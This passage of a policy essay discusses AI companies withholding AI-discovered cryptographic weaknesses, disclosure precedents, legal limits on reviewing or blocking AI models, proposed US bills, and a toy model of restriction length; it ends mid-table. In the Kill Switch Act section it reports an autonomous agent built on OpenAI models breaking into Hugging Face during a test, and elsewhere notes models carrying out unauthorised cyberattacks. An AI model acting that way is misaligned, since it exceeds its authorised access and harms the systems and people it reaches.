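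Three days earlier, on 2 December, the NSA had urged the owners and suppliers of national security systems to immediately speed up their switch to post-quantum cryptography. It also issued a joint statement with two other agencies, which The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* summarises. The agencies confirmed that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting cryptography in use, but did not name the affected systems. They saw no "immediate and widespread threat", though they expected criminals and hostile states to get similar AI capabilities eventually.

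Britain's cybersecurity agency, the NCSC, backed the American advice the next day. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told reporters of a new and "valid" discovery about algorithms in current use, according to CNA's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat*. He gave no specifics, so outsiders can't tell whether the NCSC checked the mathematics itself. Still, his confirmation makes it less likely that the companies were exaggerating.

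The companies are withholding the names of the affected algorithms, their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They have restricted access to the findings and are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. They did not say when or under what conditions they would publish the rest, or who would decide, although their close consultation with the government suggests that it has a large say.

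Outsiders cannot work out how long the findings have been kept secret without knowing when they were discovered. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) dates the private talks between the companies and the government to the summer. In VandeHei's account, which interstice (2026) reposted on LessWrong, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google reported unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

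People who know a secret can also give some of it away by acting on it. On 3 December, Google and Mozilla announced plans to move away from P-256, according to thezvi's timeline in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*. P-256 is a widely used form of elliptic-curve cryptography, one of the older public-key methods. The plans give anyone trying to rediscover the findings an obvious place to start, though they don't prove that the findings concern P-256.

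### The lattice results that Anthropic published

Anthropic had treated another set of discoveries differently. On 30 November, it published four papers on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind two of NIST's post-quantum standards, with results also found by unreleased Claude models. Knodel (2026) reports in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* that Anthropic first shared the results privately in November with reviewers including outside cryptographers and the US government.

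The main paper describes a quantum algorithm that, in theory, solves some of the problems behind the two standards faster than earlier methods. But the algorithm is faster only for keys much larger than anyone uses, and at realistic sizes it is far slower than existing attacks. A group of more than 20 cryptographers agreed that the algorithm fell far short of breaking the standards. Anthropic then published the papers and proofs so that others could test them and look for their limits.

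The company had done the same in July with its attack on the signature scheme HAWK. The attack cut the estimated effort of breaking HAWK's smallest version by a factor of about 67 million, according to ITWeb's *The lock that will always be broken*. HAWK's designers withdrew it from NIST's selection process the next day. They could act that quickly because HAWK was still only a candidate, not a method that millions of devices already depended on.

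Anthropic therefore seems to decide mainly by whether a finding threatens systems in use. That test is sensible but takes time to apply, because somebody has to establish that a result is harmless before publishing it. During the weeks when the lattice papers were under private review, rumours spread that AI had broken encryption. The day before publication, the blockchain entrepreneur Charles Hoskinson posted a hash of the main paper's title, and someone recovered the title within a day. Hoskinson had not added random characters to the title before hashing it, so anyone could check a guess at the wording by hashing it and comparing the result with his.

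Elliot Glazer, quoted by thezvi, called the secrecy "shameful" and blamed it for unnecessary panic. That criticism relies partly on hindsight, since the reviewers had to work before anybody could be sure that the results were harmless. But the rumours made the later warning harder to understand. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) presented the NSA's advice as a response to the lattice papers. This was a natural guess two days after the papers came out, but the companies later wrote that the withheld weaknesses were unrelated to them. The guess could also have misled readers about what to do, because the lattice results slightly weaken confidence in the new encryption standards, while the withheld findings are a reason to adopt those standards sooner.

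### Deadlines in software disclosure

People who find flaws in software have long faced a similar choice. Under coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the finder tells the software's maker privately and publishes later, so the maker can prepare a fix before attackers learn of the flaw. In the 1990s, some makers did nothing for months or years after being told. Finders began to set deadlines, because makers had more reason to fix a flaw if their customers would soon hear about it. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University adopted a 45-day limit in 2000. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, made 90 days the best-known standard after its launch in 2014.

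Project Zero, like Anthropic, extends its deadline by 14 days if the maker expects to have a fix ready in that time. Since 2021, Project Zero has also generally waited 30 days after a fix before publishing technical details.

Project Zero shortens the maker's deadline from 90 days to seven if somebody is already exploiting a flaw. By then, secrecy mainly keeps the flaw from its potential victims, who could switch off the affected feature or watch for intruders if they knew about it. The same reasoning would apply to a cryptographic weakness, but attacks would be harder to spot because decrypting a recorded message leaves no trace on the victim's computer.

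Ninety days is also often too short for flaws that a software update can't easily fix. The CERT Coordination Center's policy allows a different schedule when the fix requires changing an established standard. In 2017, researchers led by a team at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic found that security chips from the German manufacturer Infineon were generating weak encryption keys. They gave the company eight months before announcing the problem that October. Estonia still had to suspend the certificates on about 760,000 national identity cards in November, because many holders hadn't yet updated them.

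The Spectre and Meltdown flaws in computer processors were to be kept secret for about seven months. The secrecy ended six days early, in January 2018, because outsiders had noticed unusual changes to the Linux operating system and worked out that the changes were connected to a serious undisclosed problem.

These cases are closer to the December findings than an ordinary bug is, but each had a small number of manufacturers who could prepare a remedy. NIST's standards already provide the remedy for the December findings, and the slow part is getting everybody to adopt them. Threatening to publish the method would put pressure on thousands of organisations at once, most of which have never dealt with the finders and could not negotiate an extension.

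### The NSA's review of cryptography papers in the 1980s

The NSA has tried to influence the publication of cryptographic research before. Until the 1970s, the agency had the field largely to itself, but then university researchers began to invent strong ciphers and public-key methods. In 1977, an NSA employee warned the engineering society IEEE that publishing such work might break arms export rules. The next year, the government imposed a secrecy order on a cipher device invented by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, then lifted it after an outcry.

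The agency's director, Bobby Inman, then looked for an arrangement that researchers might accept. The American Council on Education, which represents universities, convened a study group, which recommended in 1981 that authors voluntarily send the NSA their papers before publication. If the agency thought a paper would damage national security, it would ask the author to change or withhold it, and explain its reasons as far as it could. An advisory committee could consider disputes, but the author could still publish. Davida was the only member of the study group to dissent.

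The NSA challenged few of the papers it received. That could mean it used its influence sparingly, or that authors with the most sensitive work didn't send it in. The scheme faded as the field grew. More of the research came from companies and other countries, where authors had little reason to consult an American intelligence agency, and nothing happened to Americans who ignored the process. In 1989, the NSA asked Xerox not to publish a paper on new ciphers by its researcher Ralph Merkle. A copy reached the programmer and activist John Gilmore, who posted it online.

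A voluntary arrangement may at first work better in 2026 than the earlier review did, because only a few companies have models that can make discoveries like these. The NSA can reach most of the leading American research by calling those companies, whereas before, any mathematician might have had the next result. This advantage will shrink as open-weight models improve and more people become able to do the work than are willing to ask first. The earlier review became less effective for the same reason.

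### The request to pause research

The NSA's recent request went further than the review of the 1980s because it concerned research that the companies had not yet done. Before issuing its public warning, the agency asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography work, according to reports in The New York Times and the Financial Times summarised in KIberblick's *NSA bat OpenAI und Anthropic um Forschungspause* (2026). Any further work was to be done by a small, separate team that coordinated closely with the agency. As of 4 December, neither the NSA nor the companies had confirmed or denied this. VandeHei also reports a request to pause and says it was unclear whether every company had complied.

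OpenAI had apparently already set its own limits. According to a report by The Information, described in Krone's *Verschlüsselung laut USA durch KI nicht gefährdet*, it told researchers not to use AI on mathematics that could undermine encryption, and its research chief, Mark Chen, warned that a breakthrough could "melt" the internet. In their joint statement, however, the two companies defended testing their models' cryptographic abilities, because finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) took this as apparent confirmation that the tests were continuing. A small team could continue them and still comply with part of the NSA's request.

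The companies cited Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT mathematician who received the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for her work on the foundations of cryptography. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, Goldwasser (2026) accepts that researchers should disclose dangerous discoveries carefully, especially when people need time to assess and deal with them, and welcomes closer coordination between AI companies, security agencies and cryptographers. But she objects to slowing the research. She argues that modern cryptography is strong largely because experts have spent decades openly trying to break it, and that nobody can assume a mathematical discovery will stay within one country or a few laboratories.

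Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has some commercial interest in public confidence in the field. The December findings support her argument, which doesn't depend on that interest. Two competitors found weaknesses separately within a few months, which suggests that others could do the same. If both had stopped work in the spring, the NSA might have had nothing to warn people about in December, and a hostile government could still have made the discovery.

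One clear benefit of a pause is that nobody can steal results the companies haven't produced yet. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared China could steal the companies' work and use it to advance its own efforts to break encryption. That might be a good reason for a company with poor security to stop for a few weeks while it improves its defences. It is a weaker reason for a long pause, because each month without research also leaves defenders less time before somebody less careful catches up. Restricting the work to a small team reduces the risk of theft without losing that time, so this part of the NSA's request is easier to justify.

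The NSA's interests are mixed too, because an unpublished weakness could help it intercept foreign communications. According to the New York Times report, the agency had itself been using AI to test cryptographic standards for months and was keeping the results secret. But it also publicly advises replacing old cryptography, and if organisations around the world do so, the NSA will lose much of whatever it could have gained from the weaknesses.

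### Years to replace, perhaps months to rediscover

Organisations plan to finish switching to post-quantum cryptography at very different times. WSOC-TV's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade digital security systems* reports that Cloudflare, which carries a large share of internet traffic, moved its deadline forward by two years because of "new information".

| Who is switching | Target |
|---|---|
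| Cloudflare | 2027, with most critical systems by the end of March |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | first half of 2027, with critical systems earlier |
| Google (target set before December) | 2029 |
| US federal agencies | 2030 |
| Britain's highest-priority services | start of 2031 |
| The rest of Britain's migration | 2035 |

The early dates belong to technology companies that control their own software. Other organisations have equipment whose cryptography was fixed at the factory. *Push to Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (gHale, 2026) reports the NSA's warning that the signatures devices use to check their own basic software may be difficult or impossible to update, so owners may have to buy new devices. According to LBC's *UK public transport network 'at risk'*, Whitehouse compared the job to fixing the Y2K bug, which required organisations around the world to update their systems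 before the year 2000.

Measures of progress can also mislead. Whitehouse said that about 70% of British internet traffic already had post-quantum protection. But Shachar Hirshberg, who runs the security company Artemis, told gHale's publication that his company saw no post-quantum certificates among its customers. Both can be right, because a website can use post-quantum methods to protect its traffic from eavesdroppers while still proving its identity with an older kind of certificate.

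Nobody knows how long rediscovery would take. AISI's estimate that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months covers hacking tasks, and original mathematics may be harder to match. The companies also used unreleased models, which could add to the lag. But everyone now knows there is something to find, which makes a search much more attractive. It would be unwise to count on rediscovery taking more than a year or two.

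A recent attempt to hide a cryptographic result lasted much less time than that. In March 2026, Google announced a quantum algorithm that could break a form of elliptic-curve cryptography with about a twentieth of the logical qubits (quantum computing units) that experts had thought necessary. It withheld the algorithm because of the risk of misuse. Bischoff reports in *Why mathematicians are suddenly hiding research results* that the algorithm stayed secret for only a few days. Attackers still had no quantum computer large enough to run it, so the delay probably made little difference to what they could do.

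Google had also published a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a claim is true without revealing the method behind it. Outside researchers showed that the first version could also "prove" false claims, and Google corrected it in April. A sound proof of this kind could let cryptographers check the December findings without learning the methods. The companies would still have to state what they were proving, which would probably mean naming the affected algorithm.

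A 90-day deadline doesn't suit a weakness like this. If the companies made their discoveries in September, for example, the deadline would expire in December, before they had moved their own critical systems to new cryptography. Waiting for the last organisation to switch would mean keeping the secret until 2035, far longer than it is likely to last. Even that delay wouldn't protect messages recorded before the switch, and the NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later.

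A long delay is easier for cryptographic findings than for software in one respect. Attackers can work backwards from a published software repair, as Epoch AI's tests with Firefox showed, but a switch to post-quantum cryptography reveals much less. The replacement uses different mathematics, and organisations were already planning the switch because of quantum computers. Defenders can therefore do most of the work without anyone publishing the method.

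Organizations could replace vulnerable algorithms more easily if they knew which to replace first. A hospital with thousands of old devices can't replace them all next year, and the current warning gives it little help in choosing. Naming the algorithms would also help attackers, but perhaps not much, since they can already get clues from what well-informed companies are replacing. The Defense Science Board's 1970 task force warned that secrecy about a weakness must not stop people from fixing it. That is a good reason to release the names well before the attack methods, unless the names alone would make the attack easy to reconstruct.

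It would probably be best to release the methods once the most important systems have switched, and to set a date on which someone must check. The companies' target of mid-2027 would be a natural first date. The companies might well still have good reason to keep the methods secret then, because federal agencies would have up to three years left to switch. But if another group had published the same result by then, or attackers had begun to use it, keeping the methods secret would mostly keep the details from defenders.

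## What courts and proposed laws would require of a review

The government's current review of new AI models is voluntary, and its rules are secret. If Congress made the review compulsory, developers could challenge it in court as a prior restraint. American courts have accepted a few prior restraints, but they expect them to be short and want a judge to be able to review them quickly. Members of Congress proposed several compulsory reviews in 2026, but only some come close to that standard.

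### Deadlines for censors

Ronald Freedman, who ran a cinema in Baltimore, showed a film without first submitting it to Maryland's censorship board. The state convicted him, though it admitted that the board would have approved the film. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court threw out the conviction because the board had no deadline and could hold up lawful films for too long. In the one reported appeal, a film had waited six months for final clearance.

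The Court said that a censor must either approve a work or go to court within a short, fixed period. In court, the censor has to prove that the law doesn't protect the work, and the judge has to decide promptly. In 1971 the Court set time limits for customs officers who seized obscene pictures, giving them 14 days to start a court case and 60 more to finish it.

These safeguards apply when officials judge the content of expression. In 2002 the Court held that a city issuing permits for events in its parks didn't need them, because the permits didn't depend on what people planned to say. Whether a review of AI models would need them therefore depends largely on whether testing a model for dangerous abilities counts as judging its content.

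In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) expect courts to treat compulsory approval of AI models as a licensing scheme, and to allow it if it has clear standards, quick decisions, access to a court and a burden of proof on the government. Both work at organisations concerned with AI safety and think the government should restrict dangerous models, but they advise lawmakers to assume that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, will strongly protect AI models.

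The present review would do badly on this test if it were compulsory. The capability threshold is classified, outsiders don't know when the 30 days begin, and the order provides no appeal. A developer that agreed to the review has weaker grounds to object, though it could argue that officials forced it to agree. In 1963 the Supreme Court ruled against a Rhode Island commission that had "advised" distributors which books were objectionable, because police then visited the distributors to check what they had done. But a developer would need evidence of a threat, and it would have little reason to sue if it wanted a smooth review of its next model.

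### The hydrogen bomb article

A ban on publishing a particular document must meet a harder test. In 1971 the government tried to stop The New York Times from printing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War, and lost. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that he could not say publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country, and his wording has become the usual standard.

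The government did better in 1979 against The Progressive, a Wisconsin political magazine that planned to publish an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The article's author, Howard Morland, had no security clearance and had worked out the design from public sources and interviews. The government argued that the information was secret under the Atomic Energy Act wherever it came from. In March, a federal district judge accepted that publication could do irreparable harm and blocked the article.

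The ban lasted about six months. In September a newspaper in Madison, the Press Connection, published a letter containing much of the same information, and the government dropped the case. The magazine printed the article soon afterwards. No higher court decided whether the ban was lawful, so the ruling doesn't bind other courts. Mark and Scher describe the case as the only one that directly tested whether information can be born secret.

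Morland's article was much like the dangerous findings that AI models now produce. The judge's order delayed one author but could not stop others from working out the same thing. The order did at least end once it had become pointless, whereas official classification often continues past that point.

Mark and Scher doubt that a scheme for classifying private AI research would survive in court without hard evidence of danger. The destructive power of the hydrogen bomb was well known by 1979, but when Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025, nobody had shown that AI could cause comparable destruction. The evidence has since become stronger, and AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) notes that models have carried out unauthorised cyberattacks. But to block a particular paper, the government would still have to link it to a specific and immediate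 harm.

The cryptographic weaknesses that OpenAI and Anthropic are withholding could raise this problem. The two companies are cooperating, so nobody needs a court order. But if a university mathematician found the same weaknesses and wanted to publish them, the government could probably stop her only with an injunction. A mathematical proof is plainly a form of expression. The agencies have also publicly reassured people about the immediate threat, so the government would find it harder to argue that publication would do immediate damage.

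### Source code and weights

In the 1990s, US export rules treated strong encryption software as a weapon. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption method called Snuffle as a paper and as source code, and the government told him he needed a licence. He sued. A district court agreed in 1996 that source code is speech, and in 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court for the western states also ruled for him. The panel objected that officials could delay a decision indefinitely and that applicants could not get a judge to review a refusal.

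That ruling has no legal force. The appeals court withdrew it so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case. The government relaxed the export rules in January 2000, the rehearing never took place, and the case ended in 2003 without a new precedent.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, brought a similar case because he wanted to post encryption code online for his course on computers and the law. In 2000 a different appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It also said that judges should consider what the code does when they weigh the government's reasons for restricting it. Because the rules had changed, the court sent the case back without deciding whether the old ones were lawful. Its statement about source code still binds federal courts in four states.

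Courts have since upheld many restrictions on software. Mark and Scher's examples include programs for copying protected DVDs, software that simulates nuclear reactors, and designs for untraceable guns. The judges disagreed about whether software is speech, but they accepted that the government may regulate what a program does.

Mark and Scher think that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to train and run a model but not its weights. People write training code in Python, a programming language that other engineers can read, and they discuss and improve it much as they would a paper. Nobody reads a model's trillion weights, so the weights are closer to object code, the machine-readable form of a program, which the panel in Bernstein's case left out of its ruling. On this view, a government could more easily delay the release of a model than the publication of the method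 behind it.

This distinction faces two main objections. First, a language model's function is to produce language, so it may be impossible to separate what the weights do from what they express. Second, people have a right to receive information as well as to give it. Mark and Scher cite the law professor Eugene Volokh, who points out that the Supreme Court has protected readers' right to receive even foreign propaganda. A court could therefore protect access to a model's answers without deciding that the model, or its weights, "speaks".

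The distinction is probably right for a closed model sold as a service. It is less convincing for weights that a developer publishes so that other researchers can study and modify them, because that looks more like ordinary scientific communication. A compulsory review would therefore face its greatest legal risk with open models, which are also the models where review before release matters most.

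The legal standard for a review may also depend on how officials test a model. If a court decides that the review targets particular content, the government needs a compelling reason and rules that restrict little more than necessary. Otherwise, it needs only an important reason and rules reasonably connected to it. Testing whether a model can break into a simulated network measures what the model can do, and should be fairly easy to defend. Testing whether it will write instructions for making a pathogen is closer to judging text. Mark and Scher expect the government could justify that test too, because in 2010 the Supreme Court let it ban even training terrorist groups in peaceful activities, without proof that the groups were about to attack.

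### Legion's suit over Fable 5

No court has yet ruled publicly on the June 2026 export order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the government's most forceful restriction of a model. Anthropic did not challenge the order in court, but one of its customers, a start-up called Legion, did. Legion employs developers who work from Canada, and it was building Fable 5 into software that drafts and manages cases when the order took effect and it lost access.

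TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* reports Legion's argument that no export classification covers access to a model in the cloud. Legion also argued that all leading models can find software flaws, the ability that had worried officials. Anthropic is not a party to the suit, according to The Next Web (2026).

Some lawyers outside the case share Legion's doubts. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog criticizes the letter for not explaining which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. It also suggests that Anthropic might have relied on an exemption for widely disseminated software, which exists partly to protect free access to information. That exemption seems to fit open weights better than Fable 5, whose users received answers but not the model itself.

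Legion faces other obstacles. The 2018 export law exempts most decisions under it from ordinary court review, so a challenger generally has to show that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution. The government can also argue that the case is moot because it withdrew the order after 18 days. But courts are often reluctant to drop a case when the defendant could easily do the same thing again, and the Commerce Department said it "reserves the right to reevaluate" its decision, according to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). By early December there was no sign of a ruling or a dismissal.

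An 18-day order can easily expire before a judge examines it, so a right to sue protects developers and customers much less than a rule requiring officials to justify the order within days.

### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. It would cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The *Section-by-Section Summary, FRONTIER Act* (2026), from Trahan's office, describes an emergency power with unusually detailed limits.

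Under the bill, the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines a catastrophe as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. A provisional order would need only a preliminary finding and would expire after 45 days. The developer would get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too urgent. A final order would need a written finding and would expire after 90 days unless the Secretary renewed it with a fresh finding.

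Each order would have to state its reasons and what the developer must do to have it lifted. The developer could ask for a quick hearing within the department, where the Secretary would have to justify the order. The developer could then go to the federal district court in Washington and appeal from there. Congress would receive a copy of each order, though the summary mentions no duty to publish it.

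This is much closer than the June export order to what the Supreme Court required of film censors. One important difference is that the developer has to start the court proceedings. Forty-five days is also a long wait if the hearing is slow. But courts have been more lenient about who must start proceedings when a scheme licenses a business rather than reviewing individual films, so the provision might well survive.

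The bill's limits would have made the Fable 5 order harder to issue. Officials would have had to explain in writing how Amazon's technique could lead to a catastrophe. For help with cyberweapons, the bill counts only assistance that is "not otherwise publicly available", and Anthropic said that an open model could do everything in Amazon's report. The 45-day limit alone would have changed nothing, since the government withdrew its order well before then.

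The July bill would also make this power the only way for a federal official to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A future government could probably still avoid this limit by giving a different reason. The June letter, for example, was about the risk of foreign military intelligence services obtaining the models.

Trahan announced a revised version on 19 November, with Obernolte no longer formally a sponsor. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that this version would still let the government block dangerous models but would set no binding federal safety standards. They do not say whether the 45-day and 90-day limits remain. A week after the announcement, Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) noted that the new bill's text had not yet appeared.

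### Reviews before release, and a kill switch

Other bills would require a review of every covered model, without waiting for an emergency. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would have to give the NSA access to a model before its first release and after any substantial modification. The agency would have 30 days, with a possible extension of another 30, to look for dangerous abilities in hacking and in chemical, biological and radiological weapons. The developer would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations but could release the model if the government missed its deadline.

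Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a full licensing system, in which a developer could not release an advanced model without approval. If officials were slow, the developer would have to wait, whereas Gottheimer's bill would let it go ahead. Gottheimer's approach resembles American merger law, under which companies can usually complete a deal after 30 days unless the government asks for more information or sues. Letting developers go ahead after a deadline puts pressure on officials to decide, but a dangerous model could reach the public if the NSA had too few testers to review it in time.

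A discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, from two Democrats and a Republican in the House, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them, even internally. The Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the bills. They mainly object that most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, though the emergency powers would start almost immediately. Open models have recently caught up with closed ones in well under nine months.

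The AI Kill Switch Act would apply later in a model's life, after something has gone wrong. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it in July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. Companies would have to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems and report serious incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. The department could then order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the Commerce Department and intelligence officials. Defying an emergency order could cost a company $20 million a day.

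The bill might not have covered the breach that prompted it. It applies to systems that a company offers to others and excludes incidents during structured testing, but the Hugging Face breach began during a test of an unreleased model, as Broadband Breakfast points out.

| Proposal | Who decides | What triggers it | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (July version) | Commerce Secretary | a finding of imminent catastrophic risk | 45 days, then 90 at a time |
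| American AI Security Act | NSA | plans to release a covered model | 30 days, plus a possible 30 |
| MONITOR Act | new regulator in the Commerce Department | plans to release an advanced model | until approval |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Commerce Secretary | a model that seems unacceptably dangerous | no limit reported |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Department of Homeland Security | a serious incident | no limit reported |

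None of these proposals had become law by early December. Democrats will control Congress from January, but AP expects them to struggle, partly because President Trump has resisted anything that might hold the industry back. Still, support for some power to block models is fairly broad. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft by Senate negotiators that would have created such a power, imposed a legal duty of care on AI companies and overridden state AI laws.

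The Center for American Progress criticizes the current arrangement but thinks temporary restrictions can be appropriate. The July version of the FRONTIER Act shows how Congress could write a power to impose them, with an expiry date and access to a court.

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and let the state's attorney general sue them. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The law he signed the next year, SB 53, requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but it gives no official the power to hold a model back. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from adding such duties, while Trahan's revision would let stricter state laws stand. If California later created its own review, a developer might have to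 satisfy two governments with different deadlines.

### What the public would see

Most of the proposals would make the rules of a review public because Congress would write them into law. In *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, Heath (2026) criticised Trump's June order on this point, arguing that it relied on broad executive discretion and tried to avoid both ordinary rulemaking and the courts.

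Publishing individual decisions is harder, because they may describe unfixed flaws. In an August letter posted on the U.S. Senate website, five senators asked the administration for an unclassified reply, with a classified annex if necessary. A review could use the same format. The public part would identify the model officials had restricted, the rule they applied and how long the restriction would last, and the annex would contain the test results. Judges can read classified evidence in private, so a secret annex need not prevent an appeal.

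### Amodei's waiting periods

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined a proposed law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He wants Congress to require risk assessments, testing and auditing, and independent evaluators inside AI companies, and to limit the speed of AI development. One limit would block the training or release of models that reach certain levels of ability without matching improvements in safety, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. This block would end when safety had improved enough, not on a set date, so it would need a clear standard for sufficient improvement and someone other than the developer to apply it.

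Amodei also proposes a waiting period before a new model can help build its successors. This is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems faster than people can follow. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for any new model that advances the frontier, with an exception for safety research. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, and Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that a qualified agency could extend the wait.

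The waiting period doesn't delay a model's release. A company could sell a model to the public on the day it finishes testing the model and still have to wait another two months before using it in its own AI research. The rule would also have to cover customers, or a rival developer could use the model for research before its maker could.

Fourteen days is too short for much outside study of a model. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports Amodei's view that even a limited delay stops a new model from immediately starting work on the next one. Amodei says that leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so a company that waited 90 days on its own could lose most of its lead. That is a good argument for a legal requirement that applies to everyone. But American law can't easily reach Chinese developers, whom he puts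 six to twelve months behind at most, and a rule that slowed only American companies would help Chinese open models catch up sooner.

Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models and delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, to a provisional date in January that it can extend. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the training delay, which freed staff to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in the company's systems. According to Freedom Bunker, the pause on releases will last until the company is better at spotting misuse, so Anthropic will again judge when it has met its own condition.

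### Incumbents and officials

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, called Amodei's plan the smartest version of a very dangerous idea. He objected that regulating companies with large legal teams lets them write the rules and shut out newcomers. He also complained that Amodei writes at length about making AI trustworthy but not about the officials who would have the power to stop it.

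The first complaint has some merit, since Anthropic would help shape a system that its future competitors would have to pass through. Supporters can reply that the proposals mostly exempt small companies. The strictest duties in the July FRONTIER Act apply only to developers that have revenue above $5 billion and have spent at least $10 billion on AI over three years. The Kill Switch Act covers only systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and, if the operator offers them to others, earned at least $500 million in the previous year. An article in Lawfare describes Amodei's earlier view that regulation should spare smaller companies that are not at the frontier.

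High thresholds protect a start-up while it is small, but they do less for a well-funded challenger about to cross them. A large fixed cost at that point could discourage it from trying. Licensing every company would be worse for newcomers. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes a framework under which every AI company would need a federal charter, renewed every ten years, and high-risk systems would also need approval before release.

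Le Pogam's second complaint applies to any power to block models, but lawmakers can limit the damage an official could do. An order that expires unless somebody makes a new finding is harder to abuse than one that lasts until further notice. Having to justify the order to an independent judge also discourages officials from using it to punish a company they dislike. The July FRONTIER Act includes these protections. Nobody has reported similar ones in the Kill Switch Act, although it would let one department shut down a product that millions of people use.

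Another way to limit officials' power is to let outsiders do the testing. Both the FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts rely on independent organisations to assess models. Under the July FRONTIER Act, the largest developers would hire these organisations themselves, which gives a tester a reason to please its client. To counter this, the bill would require government licensing and an annual report to Congress on whether the testers remain independent. Gottheimer thinks outside testers can help developers but lack the staff and security clearances to replace the government. He is probably right about tests that use classified hacking methods. But the NSA has its own interest in new ways of hacking, so it should not also be the only body that decides how long a model stays closed.

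## Calculating how long a restriction is worth keeping

A short calculation can show which facts matter most in deciding how long to keep a restriction. The illustrative calculation below uses invented numbers, in arbitrary units, for harms, benefits and costs. Only the speed at which open models catch up is based on measurements.

### A formula for the end date

Suppose a developer is withholding a model's weights and nobody has yet published an equal model. Let S(t) be the chance that this is still true after t months. The simplest assumption is that the chance halves every L months:

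S(t) = 2^(−t/L)

With L = 6, the chance that there is still no open equal is 50% after six months and 25% after a year.

Each further month of restriction avoids some harm, h, such as attacks by people who could not otherwise get the model. It also forgoes some benefit, c, such as the flaws that excluded defenders would have used the model to find. Both apply only until an equally capable model exists, because attackers and defenders can then use that one instead. The restriction also has a running cost, k, for guarding the weights, vetting users and reviewing the decision. This cost continues whether or not an equally capable model exists.

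One more month is therefore worth (h − c) × S(t) − k. The restriction pays while (h − c)S(t) exceeds k, so it should end at

t = L × log₂((h − c)/k)

The logarithm is the number of times the net benefit can halve before it falls to the running cost. If h = 10, c = 4 and k = 1.5, the net benefit starts at 6, four times the running cost, so it can halve twice.

| Catch-up speed | Harm avoided each month | When the restriction should end |
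|---|---|---|
| L = 6 | steady at 10 | 12 months |
| L = 3 | steady at 10 | 6 months |
| L = 6 | starts at 10 and halves every six months | about 3.9 months |

If open models catch up twice as fast, the restriction should last half as long, because it loses its effect sooner. The danger is the same in the first two rows.

In the third row, defenders are also repairing flaws and improving their security, so there is less harm left to prevent. The end date comes from solving (10 × 2^(−t/6) − 4) × 2^(−t/6) = 1.5. The period falls by more than two thirds because the harm shrinks while the forgone benefit stays at 4. After about eight months the harm would only equal the forgone benefit, so the restriction would do no good even if it cost nothing to run. With the running cost included, it should end after about five months even if no open model ever caught up.

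The end date does not need to be exact. In the first row, ending the restriction at six or 18 months still gives more than 80% of the total gain from ending it at 12. But a restriction that lasted about 34 months would do as much harm as good, and a longer one would be worse than no restriction.

### Days, months and years

Epoch AI estimated that open models trailed by four months on average in early 2026. The last column of the table is based on a 50% chance that an equally capable open model exists after four months.

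| Period | Example | Compared with four months | Chance of no open equal yet |
|---|---|---|---|
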